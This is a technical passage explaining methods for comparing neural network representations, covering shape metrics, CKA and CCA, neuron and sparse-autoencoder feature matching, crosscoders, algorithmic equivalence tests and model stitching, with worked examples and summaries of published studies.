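*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) extended this into a family of measures. The researcher chooses how to prepare the activations and which transformations to allow, then finds the allowed transformation that brings the layers closest. Allowing only permutations gives the strictest comparison. Allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance. Whitening both layers before rotating them gives an angle whose cosine is the average canonical correlation, so CCA belongs to the family.

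The allowed transformations must preserve distances, and the inverse of each must also be allowed. Aligning X to Y then gives the same result as aligning Y to X. These conditions also guarantee the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. If two layers have different widths, a researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower one. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the triangle inequality still holds in this case.

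Common dissimilarities lack this property. With 1 − CKA, for example, X is 0.286 from both Z and Z′, but Z and Z′ are 0.98 apart, much more than the sum of those two distances. A clustering program could group Z and Z′ with X, even though they have almost nothing in common by this measure. Using the angle whose cosine is CKA as the distance solves the problem. The first two distances become about 44 degrees each and the third about 89, which is their sum before rounding.

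Williams and colleagues checked how often violations occur in practice, using 1 minus an average canonical correlation, regularised so strongly that no whitening remained. Violations involved 17 of the 1,128 pairs among 48 mouse brain regions, and 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks. Replacing this measure with the corresponding angle noticeably changed the tree that a clustering method built from the brain regions. The problem matters most in surveys of many networks with similar representations, and hardly at all when a researcher compares two or three.

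They also found that comparisons allowing more flexible alignments need more inputs, because these alignments can fit chance patterns in the sample. When they treated each combination of channel and position in a convolutional layer as a neuron, the distance was still rising after they had used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The distance leveled off with fewer images when they rotated only the channels and kept the positions fixed. This version also doesn't treat an image layout and a scrambled copy of it as equivalent.

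### What a linear decoder can read

Distances between inputs matter mainly if they affect what the rest of a network can do with a layer. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) made this connection exact for linear decoders, which compute weighted sums of a layer's neurons, like a linear probe used for regression.

Choose a target, which is any list with one number per input. For each layer, find the weights whose output best matches the target, subject to a penalty. Each layer then yields a column of outputs, and the dot product of the two columns measures their agreement. Harvey and colleagues averaged this agreement over random targets whose numbers are uncorrelated between inputs and have equal variance. After normalisation, the result depends on the penalty:

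- A penalty on large weights gives linear CKA.
- A penalty on large outputs gives the average squared canonical correlation.

A mixture of the two penalties corresponds to another published measure, the GULP distance.

When the target is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the penalty is on outputs, the decoders for X and Z both reproduce the target up to a constant factor. With the penalty on weights, the decoder for X still does, but the decoder for Z gives an output proportional to (100, −100, 1, −1). Inputs 3 and 4 are close together in Z, and separating them more would need a larger weight on its second neuron.

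Which invariance is appropriate thus depends on what a researcher assumes about decoders. CKA fits the view that large weights are a drawback, perhaps because they are slow to learn or amplify noise, while CCA fits the view that the next layer can freely amplify a low-variance direction.

An average over random targets counts every possible labelling of the inputs equally, including ones that give unrelated values to two nearly identical photographs. Two layers can therefore agree well on average and still differ on the task a researcher cares about. Harvey and colleagues note that the researcher can use that task as a fixed target instead. They also give formulas for the targets on which two layers agree most and least.

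They then related the decoders' outputs to the Procrustes distance between the layers, after scaling each layer according to the chosen penalty. If the Procrustes distance is small, the outputs must be close on average. How far the converse holds depends on R, roughly the number of dimensions over which the two tables of similarities differ. If both tables have a trace of 1, the largest possible Procrustes distance is √2. At a distance of 1, the average squared difference between the outputs lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when R is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 when R is 50.

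Harvey and colleagues conclude that Procrustes distance is the stricter measure. However, part of the drop comes from scale. When the trace is fixed, the outputs from a layer with many equally strong dimensions are small, so a small difference between them doesn't show that they agree.

### Nearest neighbours

All the measures so far use every pair of inputs, and the largest distances often have the most influence. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only the closest inputs. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours in each layer and calculate the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these shares:

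mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ N_y(i)| / k,

where Nₓ(i) and N_y(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two layers.

With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of inputs 1 and 2 in X are inputs 3 and 4, and those of inputs 3 and 4 are inputs 1 and 2. In Z, inputs 1 and 2 keep the same neighbours. Inputs 3 and 4 are now each other's nearest neighbours, with inputs 1 and 2 tied for second, so only one of the two neighbours of each matches. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. Two unrelated layers would average k/(n − 1), or 0.67 here, so 0.75 is little evidence of similarity. With thousands of inputs and a small k, that baseline is close to zero.

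Because mKNN depends only on each input's k nearest neighbors, two layers can score 1 even if they arrange distant groups of inputs differently. A smaller k makes the comparison more local.

The table lists which changes leave each measure the same and gives the measure's value for two pairs from the running example. SVCCA uses the 99 per cent of variance rule, and mKNN uses k = 2.

| Measure | Reordering | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | X and Z | Z and Z′ |
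|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (variance explained) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the predicting layer | 1 | 1 |
| CCA, average correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of distances | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.09 | −0.99 |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.714 | 0.02 |
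| Procrustes distance | Yes | Yes | No | No | 12.7 | 18 |
| Procrustes angle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 39.3° | 78.6° |
| mKNN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.75 | 0.5 |

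## Matching single neurons and features between networks

Two layers can be very similar overall even when their individual neurons do not correspond, as X and Y in the running example show. This matters because an explanation of what one neuron or SAE feature does applies to another network only if that network has a counterpart.

### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li and colleagues looked for matching neurons across their four image classifiers. For each pair of networks, they computed the correlation between every neuron in a layer of one and every neuron in the same layer of the other. They then paired the neurons in two ways. Many-to-one matching pairs each neuron with the one it correlates with most in the other network, even if that neuron is already paired. One-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and maximizes the total correlation.

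Here is a small table of correlations between three neurons in network A and three in network B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.8. One-to-one matching averages 0.77 if it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, but only 0.63 if it starts with the best pair, A1 and B1, because this leaves A2 with B2. Finding the best one-to-one pairing is known as the assignment problem. Even 96 neurons allow about 10^150 pairings, too many to try, but standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm find the best one quickly.

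In the first layer, 83 per cent of the neurons had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share fell to 63, 37 and 8 per cent over the next three layers, then rose to 25 per cent in the fifth. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons for human faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

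They also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a fairly good prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. So small groups of neurons seem to correspond even where single neurons don't. Predictions for the later layers were poor even without the penalty. This may be partly because the fitting failed, since a mild penalty lowered the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423.

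When a neuron is matched to the best of hundreds of candidates, the match will be fairly good by chance. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) addresses this by choosing the partners on one set of inputs and measuring the correlations on another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares five language models and subtracts from each neuron's best correlation the best one obtained after rotating the other model's axes. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a stricter rule, keeping a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

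Brown and colleagues found that neurons matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. A moderate correlation between matched neurons is therefore not by itself evidence that training led both networks to the same features. They also copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them and trained the rest from a new random start. The later neurons then matched much better, so the axes of later layers depend partly on those of earlier ones.

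### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) looked for matching groups of neurons in two networks. Two groups match if each neuron in either group can be approximated by a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, with an error of at most ε times the length of its activation vector. Combining two matches gives another match, so there is a single largest one, called the maximum match. They found it by starting with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly deleting any that the other layer's remaining neurons couldn't approximate this closely, until no more needed deleting.

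X and R, the ReLU layer that separated dogs from cats, show how strict this is. The two neurons of X have activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and the two neurons of R have (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0).

1. R can't reproduce X's second neuron, so we delete it.
2. X's first neuron is R's first minus R's second, so it stays for now.
3. Neither neuron of R is a multiple of X's first neuron, so we delete both.
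4. Nothing remains in R to reproduce X's first neuron, so we delete that too.

The maximum match is empty, although the two layers have a canonical correlation of 1. The match would still be empty if an error of up to 0.7 were allowed.

Wang and colleagues trained several image networks five times each, from different random starts. In most convolutional layers the maximum match contained very few neurons, and in deep networks almost none. The match was often larger near the input and output, which they attribute to the shared images and labels and to the small number of weights in each early filter. Even in those layers, few matches could be broken into small groups.

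These findings are compatible with high similarity scores for whole layers. Suppose two layers share their most active directions, but each neuron combines this shared activity with some that the other layer lacks. If the other layer explains 80 per cent of each neuron's variance, the remaining error is √0.2, or about 0.45, times the length of the neuron's activation vector. With ε at 0.4, no neuron matches and the matching score is 0, while linear regression scores 0.8. CKA can also be high, since it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. The SVCCA experiments suggested that a network may need little more than those directions.

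Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really differ or the measure is at fault. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, blames the measure because layers with no match can still span isomorphic subspaces. But any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, however unrelated their neurons. Johnson's example of two small networks with no match also fails, because the first hidden neuron in both networks outputs 1 and 0 for the two inputs, which is an exact match. The better objection is that the measure applies a strict cut-off to every neuron, so it can't distinguish layers that share most of their activity from layers that share none.

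### Soft matching for layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires two layers of the same width. Many-to-one matching doesn't, but it favours wide layers because they contain more candidate neurons. Suppose the first two neurons of a layer X are uncorrelated, and let P be a layer with only the first and Q a layer with only the second. Many-to-one matching from either P or Q to X gives a perfect score, as if both were the same as X.

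*Soft Matching Distance*, by Khosla and Williams, avoids this by giving both layers the same total weight and spreading it equally over their neurons. Each neuron in a layer of N neurons has a weight of 1/N, which it can divide among several partners. With Pᵢⱼ as the weight that neuron i in one layer shares with neuron j in the other, the score is

s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where no Pᵢⱼ is negative and each neuron uses exactly its own weight. The corresponding distance, d, comes from the same weights:

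d² = min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖².

P's only neuron must split its weight equally between the two neurons in X, so its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Q also scores 0.5. X and Y score 0.707 because soft matching, unlike CKA or CCA, is sensitive to rotations. If the layers have equal widths, at least one optimal solution doesn't split any neuron's weight, so soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching. The soft-matching distance also obeys the triangle inequality.

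Khosla and Williams found that neuron axes align between networks more than expected by chance, using a score that is sensitive to rotation. When they gradually rotated one layer's axes, its score against another network's layer fell steadily, even when one network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100.

Khosla and Williams also compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear regression gave similar rankings for all the models and brain regions. Soft matching rated convolutional networks above transformers as models of the region associated with object recognition. It also rated all the networks as better models of that region than of two others. Khosla and Williams count this in soft matching's favour because the results fit expectations. This support is limited, because the results can't also serve as independent evidence for those expectations.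 Each measurement in a brain scan also combines the activity of many neurons, so the comparison is not between single neurons.

### Features across language models

If single neurons mix several features, SAE features should be better candidates for matching. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether features that correspond in two models are also arranged similarly. If the directions for two emotions are close together in one model, for example, are they close in the other? They proceeded as follows:

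1. Run both models on the same texts, and pair each SAE feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens have no keyword in common.
3. For the main results, also discard pairs in which several features share one partner.
4. Put the directions of the remaining features into two tables, with paired features in the same row, and compare the tables with SVCCA and a correlation of distances.
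5. Repeat the comparison with randomly shuffled pairs as a baseline.

The paired features had high similarity scores in the middle layers of several pairs of models, and groups of related features, such as those for emotions, were also arranged similarly. However, the filtering keeps the pairs most likely to agree, and Lan and colleagues report that removing punctuation and similar features raised the scores significantly. The shuffled baseline shows that the pairing matters, but it doesn't measure what share of either model's features have counterparts in the other. The main comparisons were between related models, such as two sizes of Pythia or two versions of Llama 3, partly because the method requires models that tokenize text the same way.

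### The same model with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a simpler test. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. They matched features one to one between the SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

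Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of features appeared in just one. The trend as seeds were added suggested that this share would level off above zero.

Some features without a counterpart were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description separated texts that activated the feature from texts that didn't with a score of 0.865, even though the feature's cosine similarity to the one it was paired with in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, features that recurred in more SAEs were easier to describe.

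Agreement between SAEs depends more on how they are designed and trained than on the matching method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many-to-one and one-to-one matching identify almost the same shared features, with an overlap of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed less when they had more features or more features active at once, and agreed more after longer training. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs with this penalty, had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

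Two SAEs can also divide the same concept differently. A larger SAE may split one general feature into several specific ones, or a specific feature for "lion" may stop a general feature for words beginning with L from activating on that word. One-to-one matching handles these cases badly. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore compares single features, groups of features and whole feature sets.

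This complicates the results of Lan and colleagues. If a feature in one language model has no counterpart in another, the models may differ, or the SAE may have found a different set of features on that run. A comparison between models therefore needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. The high scores for matched features also don't show that SAEs recover a universal list of features. Two SAEs could divide a similar space along different lines, much as X and Y describe the same four points with different axes.

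Features can also match because the SAEs share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in a public collection for Gemma 2 used the same seed, and they think this probably explains why features matched between adjacent layers in another study.

Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects, either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing one of two matched features changes the network's output in the same way as removing the other. In DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share with the number of pairs that have similar directions.

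### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching two separate sets of features by learning one set for both models. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Let h_A and h_B be the activations of models A and B on the same text. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from both, then rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder:

f = ReLU(h_A E_A + h_B E_B + c)

ĥ_A = fD_A + d_A, ĥ_B = fD_B + d_B

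Feature i has a direction in each model, row i of D_A and row i of D_B. With aᵢ and bᵢ as the lengths of these directions, the loss is

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ + bᵢ).

Researchers can use the ratio bᵢ/(aᵢ + bᵢ) to find out which model a feature belongs to. A ratio near 0 indicates that only A has the feature, a ratio near 0.5 that both models share it, and a ratio near 1 that only B has it. The two models can have different widths, but if they split text into different tokens, researchers have to line up the token positions first.

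The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to A's activations and one of length 0.4 to B's. Let λ be 1 and the feature's strength be fixed at 1. In A, a direction of length a costs (2 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 1.5. In B, a direction of length b costs

(0.4 − b)² + b = 0.16 + 0.2b + b²,

which is lowest at b = 0. The crosscoder therefore assigns the feature to A alone, although B also represents the concept.

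The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature with strength 1 and directions of length 1.5 in both models has a penalty of 3. Two exclusive features, each with strength 1 and a direction of length 1.5 in its own model, have the same total penalty and rebuild the activations equally well, so the training objective does not favor the shared feature.

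Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) described both problems in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which compares a language model before and after chat training. They checked features that seemed exclusive to the chat model by measuring how well each feature's direction in that model also accounted for the original model's activations. They proposed replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a limited number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not push small directions towards zero, and two exclusive features use up twice as much of that limit as one shared feature. With this change, they found chat-specific features for false information, personal questions and refusals. A crosscoder is still a kind of SAE, so a feature that appears exclusive should also recur with another seed before anyone treats it as a real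 difference between the models.

### Whether two networks run the same algorithm

Even if all their features matched, two networks might use them differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm, without requiring a description of that algorithm. They define an interpretation as a high-level description of an algorithm, and a network implements it if the description fits how the network computes its answer. Two interpretations are equivalent if the same networks implement both.

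Sun and Toneva generate a sample of implementations of an algorithm, since nobody can list them all. They identify the parts of a model that matter for the task, known as its circuit, and change or remove other parts. Each altered model should still run the same algorithm. They then measure how well linear maps predict the altered model's representations from the original's and vice versa, and do the same for the two models under study.

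If both models run the same algorithm, a model should be closer to its own variant than to the other model only about half the time. If they run different algorithms, it should be closer to its own variant almost every time. Each round makes this comparison once from each side. With s as the number of times a model is closer to its own variant in n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

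When each side favours its own variant half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1. When both sides always favour their own, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

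Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which have different architectures. The models had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results fit the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and other respects, so the algorithm may not be the only reason for the low score between them. Sun and Toneva also could not fully explain why two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with one of the GPT-2 models.

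Their proofs show that if two networks' representations differ by more than certain error terms allow, the networks' interpretations can't be equivalent. Similar representations limit how different the interpretations can be, but this limit is loose when each interpretation can be implemented in widely different ways. At the extreme, an interpretation that describes only inputs and outputs fits every network that gives those outputs for those inputs. Whether two networks run the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description has to be.

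Researchers could save work by studying a small model instead of a large one if the method showed that the two were equivalent. But generating the variants requires knowing which parts of each model matter for the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier circuit studies, so the comparison still depended on someone having partly interpreted both models.

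## Joining the layers of two networks

Stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's layer, which a similarity score between two tables of activations doesn't show. We feed the output of one network's early layers through a small trained map into the late layers of another, and measure how well the combined network does its task. Good performance indicates functional similarity, as opposed to the representational similarity that CCA and CKA measure.

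### How stitching works

Network A, the sender, supplies the early layers, and network B, the receiver, supplies the late ones.

1. Take layers 1 to k of A and the layers after k of B, and freeze both.
2. Place a map between them that turns A's activations h into hM + c, where M is a table of weights and c a list of constants.
3. Train M and c on the task.
4. Measure the stitched network's error on test data and subtract B's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

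For convolutional layers, the map is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same weights to the channels at every position, so it can mix channels but can't move information between positions.

A linear map can turn X, Y or Z from the running example into any of the others, so stitching treats them as equivalent, as CCA does. But stitching can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose the network containing R, the ReLU layer, tells dogs from cats by checking whether R's two neurons add up to more than 0.5. No stitch from X can make this work, because a linear map followed by that check is a linear probe on X, and no linear probe on X can separate dogs from cats. If X's network uses only X's first neuron, to tell one dog from the other, a stitch from R works perfectly, because R's first neuron minus its second equals X's first neuron.

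Like a probe, the map has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself, so an untrained sender is a useful control. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found that the penalty for an untrained sender was high at later layers but low at the earliest ones. A successful stitch at the first layer or two is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing.

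### What networks can exchange

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching to find out whether different image networks capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, whose top-ranked label is wrong for 43 per cent of ImageNet photographs. The senders were three networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scenes) and one on both. The table gives the stitched networks' error in per cent.

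| Stitched after | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Layer 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Layer 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Layer 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| Layer 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

With no trained map, the error was above 99 per cent, as we would expect if each network orders its channels differently. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are general-purpose and the fifth is more specific to the task. Later findings with untrained senders weaken the evidence from the first layer.

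Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks all learn similar representations. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, using designs that included residual networks of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching a pair together reduced accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they chose. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave a similar result.

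Bansal and colleagues then changed the training objective. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images, and only a final linear classifier uses the labels. When they stitched three such networks into an ordinary supervised one on ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 points. Poorer labels also did surprisingly little harm to the early layers. The sender's first half worked about as well as the receiver's own even when the sender had learned only to tell animals from objects, or had trained with half its labels random, but not when all its labels were random.

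Unlike a symmetric score such as CKA, joining layers can show which of two networks is better. In the experiments on the amount of data, the receiver had trained on 10,000 images. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved it, while layers from one trained on 5,000 made it worse, mostly in the middle of the network. CKA between the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images fell as low as 0 at some layers, which shows only that they differ. The results from joining layers suggested that some layers need less data than others, so the researchers trained the first and last few layers on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the rest on the full set. The resulting network came within about 2 or 3 points of normal accuracy.

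CKA between a supervised and a self-supervised network on CIFAR-10 also ranged from 0.35 to 0.9, although the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues attribute such disagreements between the two measures to directions that don't matter for classification. If we add 1,000 random columns to a layer, its CKA with the original falls, but a stitch can give those columns zero weight.

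### Matching activations or solving the task

There are two ways to fit the map. Direct matching ignores the task and chooses M so that the sender's activations come as close as possible to the receiver's. With H_A and H_B as the two activation matrices, it minimises

‖H_A M − H_B‖².

Task matching, the method in the steps above, instead trains M to make the stitched network's output correct, or the same as the receiver's. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared task matching with direct matching on three convolutional designs. Task matching preserved almost all of the accuracy at most layers of a residual network, and 80 per cent at the worst layer. Direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at others.

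Direct matching can fail because it counts every error in the activations equally, whether or not the receiver is sensitive to it. Suppose the receiver's layer is Z, its later layers use only the second neuron, and the map can pass on only one direction. Dropping the first neuron leaves a squared error of 200 and dropping the second leaves 2, so direct matching keeps the first and loses everything the receiver needs, while task matching keeps the second. Consistent with this, Csiszárik and colleagues found that task matching clearly outperformed direct matching when they restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions. The directions with the most variance are therefore not always the most useful, which is a problem for SVCCA.

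They also found that the CKA between the mapped activations and the receiver's own fell as the stitch trained and the stitched network improved. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, the average CKA after ordinary stitching between different residual networks was 0.92.

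The two kinds of similarity are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching. But the experiments with falling CKA show that this error can vary widely when the CKA score is moderate.

These results also raise doubt about whether successful stitching shows that two layers are alike, since a map may give good accuracy with activations unlike the receiver's own. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of one small residual network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the map was producing activations that differed from the receiver's usual ones but happened to give the right answers.

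Balogh and Jelasity, in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this with a very easy requirement, that each layer of a network should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Direct matching, CKA and PWCCA always met it. Task matching met it for only 64 per cent of layers in a residual network and 24 per cent in a vision transformer. In the residual network, the output of the last block could replace that of any earlier block with almost no loss of accuracy.

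Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally produces. The detector separated stitched activations from normal ones perfectly when the receiving layer was the first block and the activations came from the third block or later. The stitching map relied on the receiver's response to unfamiliar activations, much as an overly strong steering vector can. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise. Using its remaining error as the measure identified the corresponding layer in a separately trained residual network 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 per cent for CKA and 35.3 per cent for task matching. Every method did poorly on the transformers.

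### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) make a more basic objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They argue that two networks can be compatible while relying on entirely different properties of the input. This matters because networks often learn shortcuts, such as recognising an object by its usual background, and a comparison should distinguish a network that uses a shortcut from one that doesn't.

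Their first experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained the receiver to classify images by digit shape, with random colours, and a sender to classify images by colour, with random digits. They then trained and tested the stitch on images where each digit always had the same colour, so either shape or colour gave the right answer. At every layer, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone, so the colour network and the shape network would count as similar by the usual standard.

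The colour network might have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain coloured images, with no digits, into a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the stitch only on plain coloured images, and accuracy was 100 per cent at every layer. Stitching also worked when they replaced the sender with random noise, which they made by choosing one random vector for each class and scattering examples around it.

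They then tried the same idea with larger networks. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely heavily on texture, so Stylized ImageNet alters the textures of the photographs to make a network rely on shape. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before classifier | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
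| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

The last column is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. Stitching fails in the second row, perhaps because the sender performs poorly on the stylised images.

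Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. This is plausible because, if ten cluster centres lie in general position in a space of at least nine dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can send them to any ten points. The map only needs to send each cluster to a point that the receiver assigns to the right class. It can also shuffle the classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself so that it classified each digit as the next one up. When they added more noise around the centres, accuracy fell.

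The experiments with noise and birdsong are less damaging than they look, because the stitch was trained on a different task from the receiver's, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge is not normal practice. But the first colour experiment does follow normal practice, and it shows that a low penalty doesn't establish that two networks use the same information. When we can name the competing cues, such as colour and shape, we can address this problem by testing the stitched network on images where they disagree.

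The objection also applies to the claim that stitching can identify the better of two representations. Stitching the colour network into the shape network raised accuracy, but at some layers so did stitching them the other way round. Even stitching a network to itself raised accuracy. Researchers should therefore compare any improvement with the gain from a self-stitch before crediting it to the sender.

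### Training the stitch on inputs the sender confuses

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) accept the criticism and propose a different way to train the stitch. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost exactly the same response in the sender's layer as the image does. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs, with the receiver's response to each one as the target, then test it on ordinary images.

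Suppose the sender detects only colour. An artificial input needs only the right colour, not a recognisable digit. A receiver that detects shape will respond to it quite differently than to the original image, so the stitch learns the wrong targets and does badly on the test. If both networks ignore the same things, the receiver responds the same way to both inputs and the stitch still works. Training on the correct labels instead would defeat the purpose, because the targets would not depend on the receiver's response.

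Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the method reveals differences ordinary stitching misses in cases like those Smith and colleagues describe. They also find that networks trained to resist adversarial examples are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies suggested. Their experiments use one design of image classifier and small sets of images. The artificial inputs can also look unlike anything in the training data, so a low score might be partly due to the receiver's erratic response to strange images.

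### The same function from different representations

Conversely, networks can behave identically but have different internal representations, as Theiss and colleagues showed with the networks they built. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked this out exactly for networks with two linear layers. For an input x, the hidden layer is xW₁ and the output is xW₁W₂. Since W₂ can undo any invertible map applied to the hidden layer, many pairs of weights give the same output.

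Take the four rows of X as inputs, and consider three networks:

| | What W₁ does | Hidden layer | What W₂ does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Multiplies the first number by 10 | Z | Divides the first number by 10 | X |
| Network 2 | Multiplies the second number by 10 | Z′ | Divides the second number by 10 | X |
| Network 3 | Multiplies the first number by 10 | Z | Divides the first number by 10, then swaps the two | X with its columns swapped |

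Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every input, yet the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.02. Networks 1 and 3 have identical hidden layers, with a CKA of 1, but compute different functions. A stitch that divides the first number in network 1's hidden layer by 10 and multiplies the second by 10 would join network 1 to network 2 perfectly.

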